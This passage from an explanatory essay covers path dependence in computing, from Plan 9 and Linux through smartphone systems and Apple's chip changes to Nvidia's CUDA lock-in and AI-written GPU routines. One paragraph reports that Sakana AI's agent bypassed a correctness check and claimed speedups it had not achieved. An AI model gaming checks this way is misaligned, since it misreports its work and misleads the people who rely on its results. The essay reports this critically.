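Container software combines these and hides the details from most programmers. Linux name spaces are mainly useful for isolating a program, while Plan 9's were at least as useful for giving a program access to resources on other machines. Plan 9's cpu command, for example, starts a program on a distant server and gives it access to the user's files, screen, mouse and loudspeakers. Mirtchovski and Ionkov needed only one command and no special rights to print from any machine on a printer attached to their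 own. A Linux user can mount another machine's /net directory through 9P, but the browser will not use it, because Linux programs make their connections through sockets.

Unix developers sometimes improved the ideas they copied from Plan 9. When Plan 9 combines two directories that both contain a folder named lib, the user sees only the first lib. The developers of Berkeley's Unix found this "too restrictive for general purpose use" and merged the contents of such folders as well. Linux later gained a similar feature, which container software uses to build one file tree from several layers.

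Other ideas survived outside operating systems. Bill Cheswick, a former Bell Labs researcher (writing as ches, 2024), sees Plan 9's approach to compiling programs for many kinds of machine in Go, the programming language that Pike and Thompson helped create at Google. Cox, who became one of Go's main developers, had moved nearly all of Plan 9's ordinary programs to Unix after giving up on Mozilla. He thinks this collection is "probably much more widely used today than Plan 9 ever was".

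### Why copying reduces the reason to switch

The earlier switching example gives a way to judge whether this absorption was bad for users. For the user who has all the programs available, the new system is worth 30 more than the old one and moving costs 25, so the user gains 5 by moving. If the old system's developers copy features worth 10, the new system's advantage falls to 20, which is less than the cost of moving, so the user stays.

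But this user is better off. They have gained 10 without moving, more than the 5 they would have gained by moving. The same holds for any amount, because copying stops the user from moving only if it is worth more to them than the move. For people who couldn't have moved anyway, because a program they needed was missing, the whole benefit of copying is extra.

The calculation leaves out the complexity that copied features, such as the eight kinds of name space, add to the old system. That complexity makes more work for everyone who maintains the system. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the new system would have improved faster than the old one if it had won. Programmers starting from Plan 9 in 2000 might have produced something that nobody can now build by adding parts to Linux. This loss could be large, but nobody can measure it, and admirers of a failed system can easily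 imagine it.

### How much of the failure was path dependence

BeOS was also new and incompatible with the entrenched system, and it competed with Windows, which had a tighter hold on its market than Unix ever had. It still reached about 750,000 users by the District Court's count, while Plan 9 had several hundred in 2007. The dates differ, and BeOS users kept Windows on the same machine, but the gap is more than a thousandfold. An entrenched rival therefore can't be the main reason Plan 9 had so few users. More likely reasons are that AT&T, unlike Be, didn't want ordinary customers, and that for eight years most people couldn't get Plan 9 on reasonable terms.

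Entrenchment is a much better explanation of why Plan 9 didn't replace Unix. If both systems had been new in 1992, with no programs and no trained users, many programmers would probably have chosen Plan 9 for its simpler design and better networking. If Plan 9 had been twenty years older than Unix, hardly anyone would have left it for Unix. If both of these claims are true, the outcome was path dependent.

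However, Plan 9 could not have come first. Its designers were correcting mistakes they had found by using Unix for two decades, and the fast networks and graphical screens it was built for didn't exist in 1969. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this looks like second-degree path dependence, in which people choose sensibly, later learn that another choice would have been better, and find that switching is no longer worthwhile. A third-degree case, which would be a real market failure, would require that a better outcome was feasible at the time. The best candidate is a free and more compatible Plan 9 in 1992, but AT&T's lawyers wouldn't allow the free licence, and the designers had chosen not to aim for compatibility.

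## When entrenched systems were displaced

While Plan 9 was failing to attract Unix users, Linux took most of the Unix market that Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others had built. If missing programs and switching costs protect an entrenched system, newcomers should win mainly where something has removed those obstacles. Phones and Apple's computers offer further tests of this, including a case where the newcomer failed despite Microsoft's money.

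### Linux over commercial Unix

In the mid-1990s most supercomputers and many large servers ran a commercial version of Unix, such as Sun's Solaris or IBM's AIX. These versions differed from one another and mostly ran on their makers' own processors. TechCentral.ie's *Linux dominates supercomputing* (2017) gives this as one reason Linux displaced them.

Unix once ran 96% of the machines on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, according to Hemsoth (2013), in *Linux Foundation Maps Top500 Run*. The first Linux machine made the list in 1998. Its builders describe it in Warren, Skillman and colleagues (2016), *Data-Intensive Supercomputing in the Cloud*. Linux's share then grew like this:

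| List | Share running Linux |
|---|---|
| June 1998 | 0.2% (one machine) |
| November 2002 | 14% |
| 2004 | About 50% |
| November 2007 | 85% |
| June 2010 | 91% |
| June 2013 | 95% |
| November 2017 | 100% |

The first two figures come from Command Linux's *Linux In TOP 500 Supercomputers Statistics 2026*, a less reliable source than the others. The 2004 and 2013 figures come from Hemsoth, the 2007 figure from Linux Magazine's *Top 500*, and the 2010 figure from Linux Pro Magazine's *Of the 500 Fastest Supercomputers, 455 Run on Linux*. Slashdot's *All 500 of the World's Top 500 Supercomputers Are Running Linux* (2017) reported that the last two Unix machines, a pair of IBM computers in China, dropped off the list in 2017. Linux took six years to run on half the machines on the list and 19 years to run on all of them.

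Supercomputer users gave up very little by switching because they wrote many of their own programs, had the source code, and had to recompile it for new machines anyway. Warren and colleagues recall that building their first cluster, a group of ordinary computers working together over a network, added little to the effort they had already put into their application software.

Early Linux clusters weren't always cheaper for their speed than other supercomputers. *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (Bader, 2026) contrasts them with ASCI Red, a 1997 machine that cost about $46 million and ran special operating systems on 9,216 Intel processors. ASCI Red performed 1.34 trillion calculations per second, at a cost of about $34,000 for each billion. NASA's target for Beowulf, the project that made Linux clusters popular, was a billion per second for less than $50,000. The early clusters' advantage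 was that a research group could buy a small one. As PC parts improved, clusters grew, and by 2004 they made up most of the new systems on the list, according to *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022).

Linux's lack of a licence fee mattered more in large clusters. Hemsoth notes that vendors commonly charged for each node, or computer, in a cluster. At a hypothetical $500 per node, an operating system for 2,000 nodes would cost $1 million. Laboratories could also adapt Linux to unusual hardware without asking a vendor. Linux Foundation's *20 Years of Top500 Data Show Linux's Role in Supercomputing Breakthroughs* calls Linux "the single driving force" behind the disproportionate growth in supercomputing capacity. That claim is hard to believe because the foundation promotes Linux, and especially because it also says that the chips were primarily responsible for the rise in speed.

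It's FOSS asks why BSD, which was also free and open to modification, didn't catch on for supercomputers. The *Cluster Computing White Paper* reports that Donald Becker chose Linux for the first Beowulf cluster partly because BSD had licensing problems at the time, and that later clusters based on Beowulf used Linux too. This is a likely answer, and it means the outcome of the contest to replace Unix was itself path dependent.

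A new operating system would have fewer openings today, because only 27 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest TOP500 has ever recorded. At that rate, an operating system that ran on every new machine would need more than nine years to fill the list.

On ordinary servers, the best long series comes from the research firm IDC, which measures what buyers spend on new servers with each system:

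| Period | Unix | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 34% | 11% | 35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2007 | 33% | 13% | 37% |
| First quarter of 2012 | 18% | 21% | 50% |

The 2005 shares are calculated from revenue totals in Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Servers Catching Up with Unix* (2006) and LinuxInsider. The later shares come from Prickett Morgan's *Linux and Windows Server Sales Outpace the Market in Q4* (2008) and Kerner's *Linux Server Revenues Growing Faster Than Windows, Hit $2.4 Billion in 1Q12* (2012).

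Linux took about twenty years from its first release to overtake Unix in server revenue. It must have overtaken Unix in the number of machines well before that, because Unix servers cost much more. Kerner says that IDC couldn't count servers on which companies had installed Linux themselves.

Windows gained even more revenue than Linux over these years. Yet Windows servers in the early 2000s usually crashed or needed a restart every two weeks, according to an article from USENIX, an association for computer systems researchers. Many buyers were probably offices that already used Windows on their desktops, so Microsoft's installed base on desktops would have helped it in the server market.

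IDC twice underestimated how fast Unix would decline. In 2004 it predicted that Windows would overtake Unix by 2008, according to InternetNews' *Unix Still (Kind of) Holding Its Own*, but this happened in 2005. Information Security Buzz's *The Last Days of Unix* reports that IDC later expected Unix server revenue to fall only from $10.2 billion in 2012 to $8.7 billion in 2017. *Linux Server Revenues Rise as UNIX Falls in 3Q13* (Kerner, 2013) put that revenue at $1.3 billion for the third quarter of 2013, down 31% from a year earlier. Even if that was a weak quarter, sales were already far below the pace forecast for 2017. The feedback between users and developers that protects a popular system also speeds up its decline.

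Companies could move many of their own programs cheaply, since Prickett Morgan says Unix applications usually recompiled on Linux without any changes to the code. Suppose a bank needs to replace 20 Unix servers. New ones cost $30,000 each, while PC-based servers that run Linux and do the same work cost $6,000. By moving, the bank saves

20 × ($30,000 − $6,000) = $480,000.

Moving to Linux is clearly worthwhile for the bank if recompiling and testing its program costs $90,000, but if it had to rewrite the program for $600,000, it would buy more Unix servers instead. Companies depended on suppliers for Linux versions of the programs they bought. Oracle released its database for Linux in 1998, and IBM announced that it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. Both expected to profit from selling products for Linux.

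Prickett Morgan treats Linux as a cheaper version of Unix and adds their sales together. Their combined share in late 2007 was about 46%, which he says was roughly what Unix had alone during the dot-com boom. On this view, customers changed suppliers but kept the system. This fairly describes programmers' experience, since most of their Unix knowledge still applied. But for Sun, which had to sell itself to Oracle in 2010, the change of supplier mattered more than the system's survival.

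### iOS and Android over Symbian and Windows Mobile

Nearly two-thirds of the smartphones sold in 2007 ran Symbian, which Nokia used on most of its models. About one in eight ran Microsoft's Windows Mobile. Both systems had thousands of programs. Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, and the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. By the end of 2012, Android and iOS made up about 90% of smartphone sales and Symbian about 1%.

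Neither newcomer could run Symbian's programs, but the touchscreen had made those programs less valuable. Developers had designed them for small screens with keypads, and had designed Windows Mobile programs for a stylus. Suppose redesigning a program for a touchscreen costs $100,000 on Symbian, while redesigning it and moving it to the iPhone costs $130,000. Before touchscreens, a developer who stayed with Symbian could keep selling the old program and avoid the whole cost of a new version, but once the program had to be redesigned anyway, staying saved only $30,000.

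Most future smartphone users also had no Symbian habits to unlearn. People bought about 120 million smartphones in 2007 and about 680 million in 2012, so a large majority of the later buyers can't have owned a Symbian phone in 2007. In Arthur's model, a lead becomes permanent when it is large compared with the strength of people's preferences. Symbian's lead was small, and the iPhone gave people a strong preference for something else.

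Apple found iPhone users before it needed outside developers. The first iPhone had no app store, but people bought about six million of the phones for the device itself and for Apple's own programs, which included a good web browser. When the App Store opened in July 2008 with about 500 apps, developers could already sell to those customers.

Google gave Android to phone makers for free and offered developers $10 million in prizes. Phone makers wanted it because they had to compete with the iPhone, and they brought in users through the phones they were already selling. Android also used the Java programming language, which many developers knew, and the Linux kernel. In an essay on the history of Unix, Haldar suggests that Google chose Linux because so many people had already worked on it, even though most of that work was for much larger machines.

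Programmers found Symbian difficult to write for, and Nokia hastened its end by announcing in February 2011 that its future smartphones would run Windows Phone. Liebowitz could reasonably describe Symbian's displacement as a better product winning, which is how he thinks markets usually work. The outcome is also consistent with the account based on network effects, because the iPhone was so much better that it could attract buyers before it had any outside apps.

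### Windows Phone

Microsoft released Windows Phone in late 2010 to replace Windows Mobile, whose programs it couldn't run. The smartphone market was still contested, since Symbian was still the best-selling system that year. But Nokia's first Windows phones arrived only in November 2011, when Android already had half the market.

Microsoft tried to pay for both sides of the market. It gave Nokia about $250 million a quarter for using Windows Phone, though Nokia also paid licence fees back. It financed versions of popular apps for the system, which could each cost between $60,000 and $600,000 to develop. In 2014 it bought Nokia's phone business for more than $7 billion, and the next year wrote off $7.6 billion on the purchase.

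Windows Phone's worldwide share of smartphone sales peaked at between 3% and 4% in 2013, though it briefly reached about 10% in the largest European markets. By the end of 2016, its worldwide share had fallen to 0.3%.

Windows Phone had about 300,000 apps at its height, but it lacked some important ones. Instagram arrived late and Snapchat never did. Google didn't make a YouTube app for Windows Phone, and in 2013 it blocked the one that Microsoft had written. Microsoft couldn't easily solve that problem with money, because Google had its own phone system to protect. The $7.6 billion that Microsoft wrote off would have paid for 76,000 ports at $100,000 each, but an app's owner must also keep updating a port for as long as it has users. When Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft vice-president who worked on Windows, gave up on the phones in 2017, he said the company had paid developers and even written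 apps for them, but the "volume of users is too low for most companies to invest".

Price and bad decisions also contributed. Microsoft charged phone makers for Windows Phone until 2014, while Android was free. In 2012 it introduced a version based on a new kernel and didn't let people install it on existing Windows phones, which gave its most loyal customers a reason to consider other phones. We can't tell how well the system would have done without these mistakes. Still, Windows Phone is better evidence for the applications barrier than OS/2 is, because reviewers generally liked it and Microsoft kept funding it for years.

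### HarmonyOS in China

In 2019 the US government restricted Huawei's access to American technology, and Google suspended some of its business with the company (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices*, in the state-run Global Times). Huawei could still use Android's open-source code, but its new phones could no longer include Google's apps or app store. This badly hurt its sales abroad, but customers in China lost little because Google's services were already unavailable there.

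Huawei left Android in stages:

1. In 2021 it released HarmonyOS 2 for phones. This version still contained Android code, so people could install it on phones they already owned and keep their apps.
2. From 2023 it pressed developers to write native apps, meaning apps made for HarmonyOS itself. It offered them money and technical help, and concentrated on about 5,000 apps that by its own estimate took up 99.9% of users' time.
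3. In October 2024 it launched HarmonyOS 5, which has its own kernel and no Android code. An Android app can't run on it directly, because the functions that the app calls are no longer there.
4. During 2025 it moved its new phones in China to the new system.

It was important that Huawei already had a huge number of customers on its phones before it asked developers for native apps. It could tell developers when Android apps would stop working, so those who did nothing would lose existing customers, whereas developers who ignored Windows Phone lost only the chance of new ones.

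In November 2026, about 25 months after the launch, Huawei announced that more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers were running HarmonyOS 5, 6 or 7. Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026) also reports more than 460,000 apps and services. Both figures are Huawei's own, and the second overstates how many programs developers have written for the system. In August, Huawei counted just over 100,000 native apps among the more than 400,000 available, according to TechNode's *Huawei says HarmonyOS native apps top 100,000* (2026). The rest probably include small services that need no installation and Android apps that run inside a container, which restores some of the compatibility Huawei had removed.

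In August Huawei expected to have 100 million devices on HarmonyOS 6 alone before the end of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei targets 100 million HarmonyOS 6 devices* (2026). The November device total covers three versions, so it doesn't show that Huawei has met that target. China's industry ministry calls HarmonyOS the third-largest mobile system in the world, according to TechNode's *HarmonyOS becomes the world's third-largest mobile operating system, China's MIIT says* (2026). HarmonyOS is also third in Counterpoint Research's sales figures for 2026, but far behind Android and iOS.

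Government support also helped. The city of Shenzhen, where Huawei is based, published a plan in 2024 to promote native apps, and state-owned banks and public services built their own. Nobody seems to have measured how many apps would have appeared without this support. Liu and Zhang quote an industry representative who says the sanctions pushed China to invest more in operating systems. The timing supports this, since Huawei would have had little reason to abandon Android if the old terms had still been available.

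A forced move is weak evidence of a new system's quality, as the earlier switching example shows. That user would gain 30 from the new system's design but lose 40 in missing programs and 25 in moving costs, a net loss of 35. If sanctions then made the old system worth 40 less, the user would move, because losing 35 is better than losing 40, but would still be worse off than before the sanctions. HarmonyOS may well be a good system, but its 100 million devices are mainly evidence that Huawei could keep its customers when it changed systems.

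### Apple's changes of processor

Apple has changed the type of processor in its Macs three times: from Motorola's 68000 family to PowerPC in 1994, from PowerPC to Intel in 2006, and from Intel to its own chips in 2020. Each time, the new processor couldn't execute the instructions in existing programs. The operating system stayed much the same, so these changes were easier than a move from Unix to Plan 9, but Apple still had to persuade developers to release new versions of their programs.

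For the latest change, Apple included a translation program called Rosetta 2. It works in this way:

1. When someone installs or first opens an Intel program, Rosetta translates its instructions into those of Apple's chip and saves the result.
2. The Mac runs the saved translation from then on. If the program creates new instructions while it is running, as web browsers do, Rosetta translates those as they appear.
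3. The program calls the same macOS functions as before to open files or draw windows, so nobody has to imitate a foreign operating system.

Apple also gave its chips a mode that follows Intel's rules for the order of memory reads and writes. Without it, translated programs would have run much more slowly. Many of them ran at least as fast on the first Macs with Apple chips as they had on the previous Intel models, so users gave up almost nothing by switching.

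A good translator reduces the pressure on developers to write native versions, just as a good Linux compatibility layer does. Apple countered this with deadlines. It announced its move away from Intel in June 2020 and promised to convert all its models within about two years, though it took three. Apple has said that macOS 26, released in 2025, is the last version for Intel Macs, and that it will keep the full version of Rosetta only through macOS 27. The earlier move to Intel went faster. Apple announced it in June 2005, had converted every model by the end of 2006, and removed the original Rosetta in 2011.

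These dates settled everyone's expectations, which can decide the outcome in Katz and Shapiro's model. Mac developers didn't have to guess what others would choose, because only Apple sold Macs and it would soon sell only one kind.

Microsoft attempted a similar change without these advantages. In 2012 it began selling tablets with ARM processors, the type Apple now uses, but they couldn't run existing Windows desktop programs. It wrote off $900 million on them the following year. Since 2017 Windows has been able to run Intel programs on ARM computers by translating them. But other companies make most PCs, and many of them still use Intel and AMD chips, so Microsoft can't set a date for moving all PCs to ARM.

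### Which conditions recur

The table compares the cases. "One owner" means that the same company controlled both the old system and the new one.

| Case | Old programs still ran | New kind of device | Lower price | Sponsor paid both sides | Compulsion | One owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux over Unix | Yes, often after recompiling | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Won |
| iOS over Symbian | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Won |
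| Android over Symbian | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Won |
| Windows Phone against iOS and Android | No | No | No, until 2014 | Yes | No | No | Lost |
| HarmonyOS over Android | Yes, until 2024 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Only on Huawei's devices | Won on Huawei's devices in China |
| Apple's new processors | Yes, by translation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Won |

In every case where the newcomer won, either the old programs kept running during the change or a new kind of device had made them less valuable. Windows Phone had neither advantage. This fits the theory that users stay mainly because of the programs they would lose. A lower price helped Linux and Android, but iOS won with expensive phones. Apple and Huawei successfully forced users to switch, but both also kept old programs running for a time.

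The systems that displaced entrenched ones were not always better designed. The iPhone was clearly better than its rivals for most people, but Linux was overtaking Solaris when Solaris had a more advanced file system and better tools for finding faults. People also tended to change systems when they were buying new hardware anyway, which made switching easier. That can't have been enough by itself, since Windows Phone failed despite having the same opportunity every time someone replaced a phone.

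The table can't show how often a newcomer that meets one of these conditions succeeds, since five of the six rows were included only because the newcomer won. OS/2 lost even though it could run many Windows programs and had IBM's money. The touchscreen gave an opening to iOS and Android, but also to Windows Phone, Palm's webOS, Samsung's Bada, Nokia's MeeGo, BlackBerry 10 and Mozilla's Firefox OS. Those six all failed, although BlackBerry 10 could run many Android apps and Firefox OS was free for phone makers. Two of these eight phone systems therefore succeeded, and counting more obscure ones would lower the rate further.

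## Nvidia's CUDA and the cost of changing AI chips

Most AI companies train and run their models on Nvidia's chips, and most software for those chips depends on CUDA, a programming system that Nvidia released in 2007. AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make rival AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google's and Amazon's provided much of the rest. Nvidia's share is smaller than Windows' share of PCs in the 1990s, but a company that changes chips faces some of the same obstacles as a PC user who wanted to leave Windows.

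### From a line of Python to a chip

Programmers describe a model in a framework, a library that lets them write it in a fairly short Python program. The most popular framework is PyTorch, and Google's JAX is another. Nearly all of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. When a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices on an Nvidia chip, roughly this happens:

1. PyTorch checks the sizes of the matrices and which chip holds them, then calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic.
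2. cuBLAS chooses a GPU routine that suits those sizes. A GPU routine is a small program that runs on the chip itself. (Programmers usually call it a kernel, but it has nothing to do with an operating system's kernel.)
3. CUDA and the driver put the routine and the memory addresses of the matrices in a queue that the chip reads.
4. Thousands of threads on the chip each calculate a small part of the answer.

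A compiler can also generate new GPU routines. Triton, from OpenAI, turns Python-like code into instructions for Nvidia or AMD chips. Google's XLA takes a model's whole list of calculations and produces code for Google's chips, called TPUs, or for GPUs. Each chip maker supplies its own version of the lower layers:

| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Google | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, MindSpore |
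| Compiler | Triton, XLA | Triton, XLA | XLA | Part of CANN |
| Matrix library | cuBLAS | hipBLASLt | Mostly part of XLA | Part of CANN |
| Language for GPU routines | CUDA C++ | HIP | Pallas | Ascend C |
| Driver | Nvidia's | AMD's | Google's | Huawei's |

CUDA makes up most of Nvidia's software stack below the machine-learning framework. AMD's equivalent is ROCm, and Huawei's is CANN. Maincode, a company that wrote its own software for running models on AMD chips, describes ROCm as "in effect, a small operating system", because it schedules work, moves data in memory and communicates with the hardware.

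A model written entirely in PyTorch may need hardly any changes for AMD. PyTorch's AMD version accepts "cuda" as the name of the chip, so many old scripts run unchanged. Google introduced TorchTPU in October 2026 to run PyTorch on TPUs with few changes, and Amazon has announced TorchNeuron for its Trainium chips. But ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда* (2026) warns that models may run more slowly on these chips because PyTorch's developers tuned it for CUDA.

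A company's own CUDA routines are harder to move. HIP closely imitates CUDA, so a tool can replace "cudaMalloc", which reserves memory, with "hipMalloc". But threads run in groups of 32 on Nvidia's chips and 64 on AMD's data-centre chips, and a routine that assumes 32 may leave half the group idle or add up the wrong numbers. TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips work so differently that programmers usually have to rewrite the routines from scratch.

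A compatibility layer called ZLUDA lets some compiled CUDA programs run on AMD chips. AMD paid for its development until 2024, and Nvidia's licence forbids translating compiled CUDA code for other companies' chips.

### How the costs compare with changing operating systems

Existing CUDA code keeps companies on Nvidia's chips much as existing programs keep people on Windows, and Nvidia's tuned libraries help make that code fast. Engineers who know CUDA are also easier to find than engineers who know AMD's ROCm. Buyers also need to trust that thousands of chips will work for years. Microsoft dropped AMD after one generation of chips because of unreliable memory and poor software, according to *Can AMD Break the CUDA Moat* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Microsoft skipped two generations before deciding to buy AMD's chips again. AMD admitted in 2025 that its software had far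 more bugs than Nvidia's, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD 2.0* (2025).

But the economics of a port are very different. A few companies buy a large share of AI chips, and each runs only a few models on most of them. Suppose that moving a model to AMD costs $20 million and that AMD's chips then do the same work for 10% less. The port pays for itself once the company has moved

$20 million / 0.1 = $200 million

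of computing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If it moved a tenth of that, it would save $89 million in six months. A university group that spends $500,000 a year would save only $50,000, so it would stay with Nvidia.

A large buyer can also switch gradually, which most people changing operating systems can't do. It can run one model on AMD chips and leave the others on Nvidia. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips and matches each job to the chips that suit it best.

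Some of the cost recurs, however, because companies release new models and chips every few months. AMD's engineers describe this in a guide to training DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model from April 2026. The model mixes three kinds of attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier parts of a text. AMD says each of the model's main design choices breaks an assumption in the standard training code.

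### Running a model fast enough

A new model often runs on AMD's chips within days of its release, but slowly. SemiAnalysis first tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on AMD's MI355X four days after the model came out. Three months later, the same chip could handle up to 19 times as much work, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference*. All of the gain came from better software and settings.

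Sometimes a single software fix closes most of the performance gap between AMD's and Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, developers corrected how vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, selected AMD's fast attention routine. In a test of the model Kimi K2.5, this raised the speed for each user from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* found that the fix brought the MI355X to about 67% of the performance of Nvidia's B200. For a buyer who cared only about this model, the AMD chip would therefore be better value only if its total cost were less than about 67% of the B200's.

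Tuning takes so much work partly because the best GPU routine depends on the exact matrix sizes. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) gives an example from MiniMax M3, a model that engineers split across eight MI355X chips. Part of the model has 64 units, so each chip gets eight. Another part has only four, so each chip needs a copy of one. Each chip's matrix is therefore wider than one-eighth of the original, and a routine tuned for exactly one-eighth would fit it poorly.

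The matrix sizes also change while the model answers a question. It first processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once. It then writes its answer one token at a time, using matrices that often have only a few rows. A company might need different GPU routines for the two stages.

Software explains only part of Nvidia's lead. In the Kimi test, the MI355X remained 4.7 to 5.3 times behind Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips so closely that they can work almost as one. AMD could connect only eight MI355X chips this way. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Advancing AI* had predicted that operations in which all the chips exchange data would run at least 18 times slower on AMD's system. Even a perfect copy of CUDA wouldn't fix that. AMD's next system, Helios, should narrow the gap because it also connects 72 chips.

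### The hardware lottery

Chips and their software can also influence which ideas AI researchers pursue. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better in principle.

Hooker's main example was neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly. Neural networks became dominant only after researchers began to train them on GPUs, which companies had built for video games. Hooker cited a 2012 project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did similar work with two processor cores and four GPUs.

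She also worried about ideas that were losing at the time. Capsule networks, a proposed way to recognise objects from different angles, relied on calculations that GPUs and TPUs performed badly. This doesn't show that capsule networks were better. As with the Dvorak keyboard, people would have to develop the losing technology properly to find out, and the theory predicts that few will.

Hooker's argument has held up fairly well. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which suit GPUs because they can process all the tokens of a training text at once in large matrix multiplications. Some researchers who proposed alternatives had to adapt them to GPUs. In 2024, Tri Dao and Albert Gu redesigned their Mamba model to do most of its computation through matrix multiplication, which made its central part two to eight times faster.

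But chips haven't stopped researchers from changing the transformer. Most of Qwen3.5's attention layers keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them. Like DeepSeek's unusual design, this method became practical because somebody wrote fast GPU routines for it. The hardware lottery is now less of an obstacle for laboratories that can write their own routines, and AI that writes them will help smaller groups too. Ideas that can't be expressed as matrix multiplication are still at a disadvantage.

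### Anthropic's three-day port

In November 2026, before its planned IPO, Anthropic told investors that one of its models, Claude Mythos, had done most of the work of moving Claude to AMD's chips. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said Mythos got Claude running on AMD in three days "with basically no human intervention". Mythos wrote or ported nearly all of the GPU routines. This work had previously taken up to 12 months, according to *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026).

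IBTimes' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026) reports that Mythos took three days to get prompt processing for one Anthropic model running on AMD's MI355X "at a useful performance level". The three days don't include the second stage, in which the model writes its answer, or training, or the work of keeping thousands of chips running reliably.

Three days is also hard to compare with "up to 12 months", because the longer figure is a maximum and IBTimes says only that the work used to take months. Anthropic was also unusually well prepared, and a company with only CUDA code would have more to change. According to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic already ran Claude on three other kinds of chip and had built its own compilers and a software layer for moving work between them.

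Still, this is a very large improvement in the most specialised part of the job. If AI cut the cost of the port in the earlier example from $20 million to $200,000, the company could recover it by moving only $2 million of computing, instead of $200 million. Porting would then save money for many medium-sized companies, though not for the university group.

Porting GPU routines suits AI agents because, as with Ginux, they can check their results against a working original. AMD's compiler and most of its GPU routines are open source, so agents can easily study them. SemiAnalysis thinks this puts AMD in a better position than Nvidia for this kind of work.

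### Tests of AI-written GPU routines

Independent tests from early 2025 show how quickly this ability has developed. In *KernelBench* (2025), Anne Ouyang, Simon Guo and colleagues at Stanford gave AI models 250 pieces of PyTorch code and asked for faster GPU routines that produced the same results. On a first attempt, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. They did much better when they could run their code and see the errors and timings. DeepSeek's R1, for example, went from beating PyTorch on 36% of medium-difficulty tasks to beating it on 72%.

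METR, which evaluates AI models, removed faulty tasks from the same test and gave the models more attempts and better tools. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), it reported that the models then made the code about 1.8 times as fast on average. METR argued that the original test had understated what models could do.

These scores are nearly two years old and much too low for current models. They are also for CUDA code on Nvidia chips, while a port to AMD or Huawei chips requires code that appears less often in models' training data.

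AI agents can also exploit mistakes in a test. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had made some GPU routines 10 to 100 times faster. Other programmers soon found that a routine with a reported 150-fold gain was about three times slower than the original. The system had bypassed the check for correct answers, and Sakana admitted the error. Anyone who uses AI to port a model therefore needs a check that the agent can't bypass, such as comparing the complete model's outputs on both chips.

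Chip makers now offer such agents to their customers. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes an agent that plans changes to a GPU routine, finds or sets up tests, and remembers what worked. AMD reports improvements for routines in three programming languages, but it chose the examples itself.

### DeepSeek and Huawei

Chinese companies have a stronger reason to leave CUDA, because the US government restricts exports of Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The US later allowed some sales again. As with HarmonyOS, the move to Huawei's chips is weak evidence of their quality, because the restrictions left companies with fewer alternatives.

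Training proved much harder to move off Nvidia's chips than running finished models. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and couldn't complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's chips instead and planned to run it on Huawei's. Training requires more kinds of GPU routine than running a finished model, and thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, so a fault in one can interrupt the rest.

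Huawei has since made CANN open source, which lets other companies fix and extend it. When DeepSeek released an experimental model in September 2025, software for running it on Ascend chips was available the same day. DeepSeek also published some of its GPU routines in both CUDA and TileLang, a language meant to work on several kinds of chip. In December 2026 it released the code it uses to run models on Huawei's chips, and said the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode.

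DeepSeek, which has some of the best GPU programmers in the industry, has now solved the problem of running models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its success doesn't show how well CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA, works for a company without such experts, or whether DeepSeek would have chosen it if Nvidia's chips had been freely available.

### Is the lock-in ending?

Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, says he hardly ever discusses CUDA with customers any more, because most of them now work with frameworks and programs for running models, which handle the lower layers automatically, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026). In July 2026 the industry analyst Bob O'Donnell said that Triton and AI tools for rewriting CUDA code were making Nvidia's advantage less important. Another analyst, Sarbjeet Johal, replied that rivals couldn't match in a year or two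 the libraries Nvidia had built over 18 years, as SiliconANGLE's *AI hardware competition heats up at AMD Advancing AI* (2026) reported.

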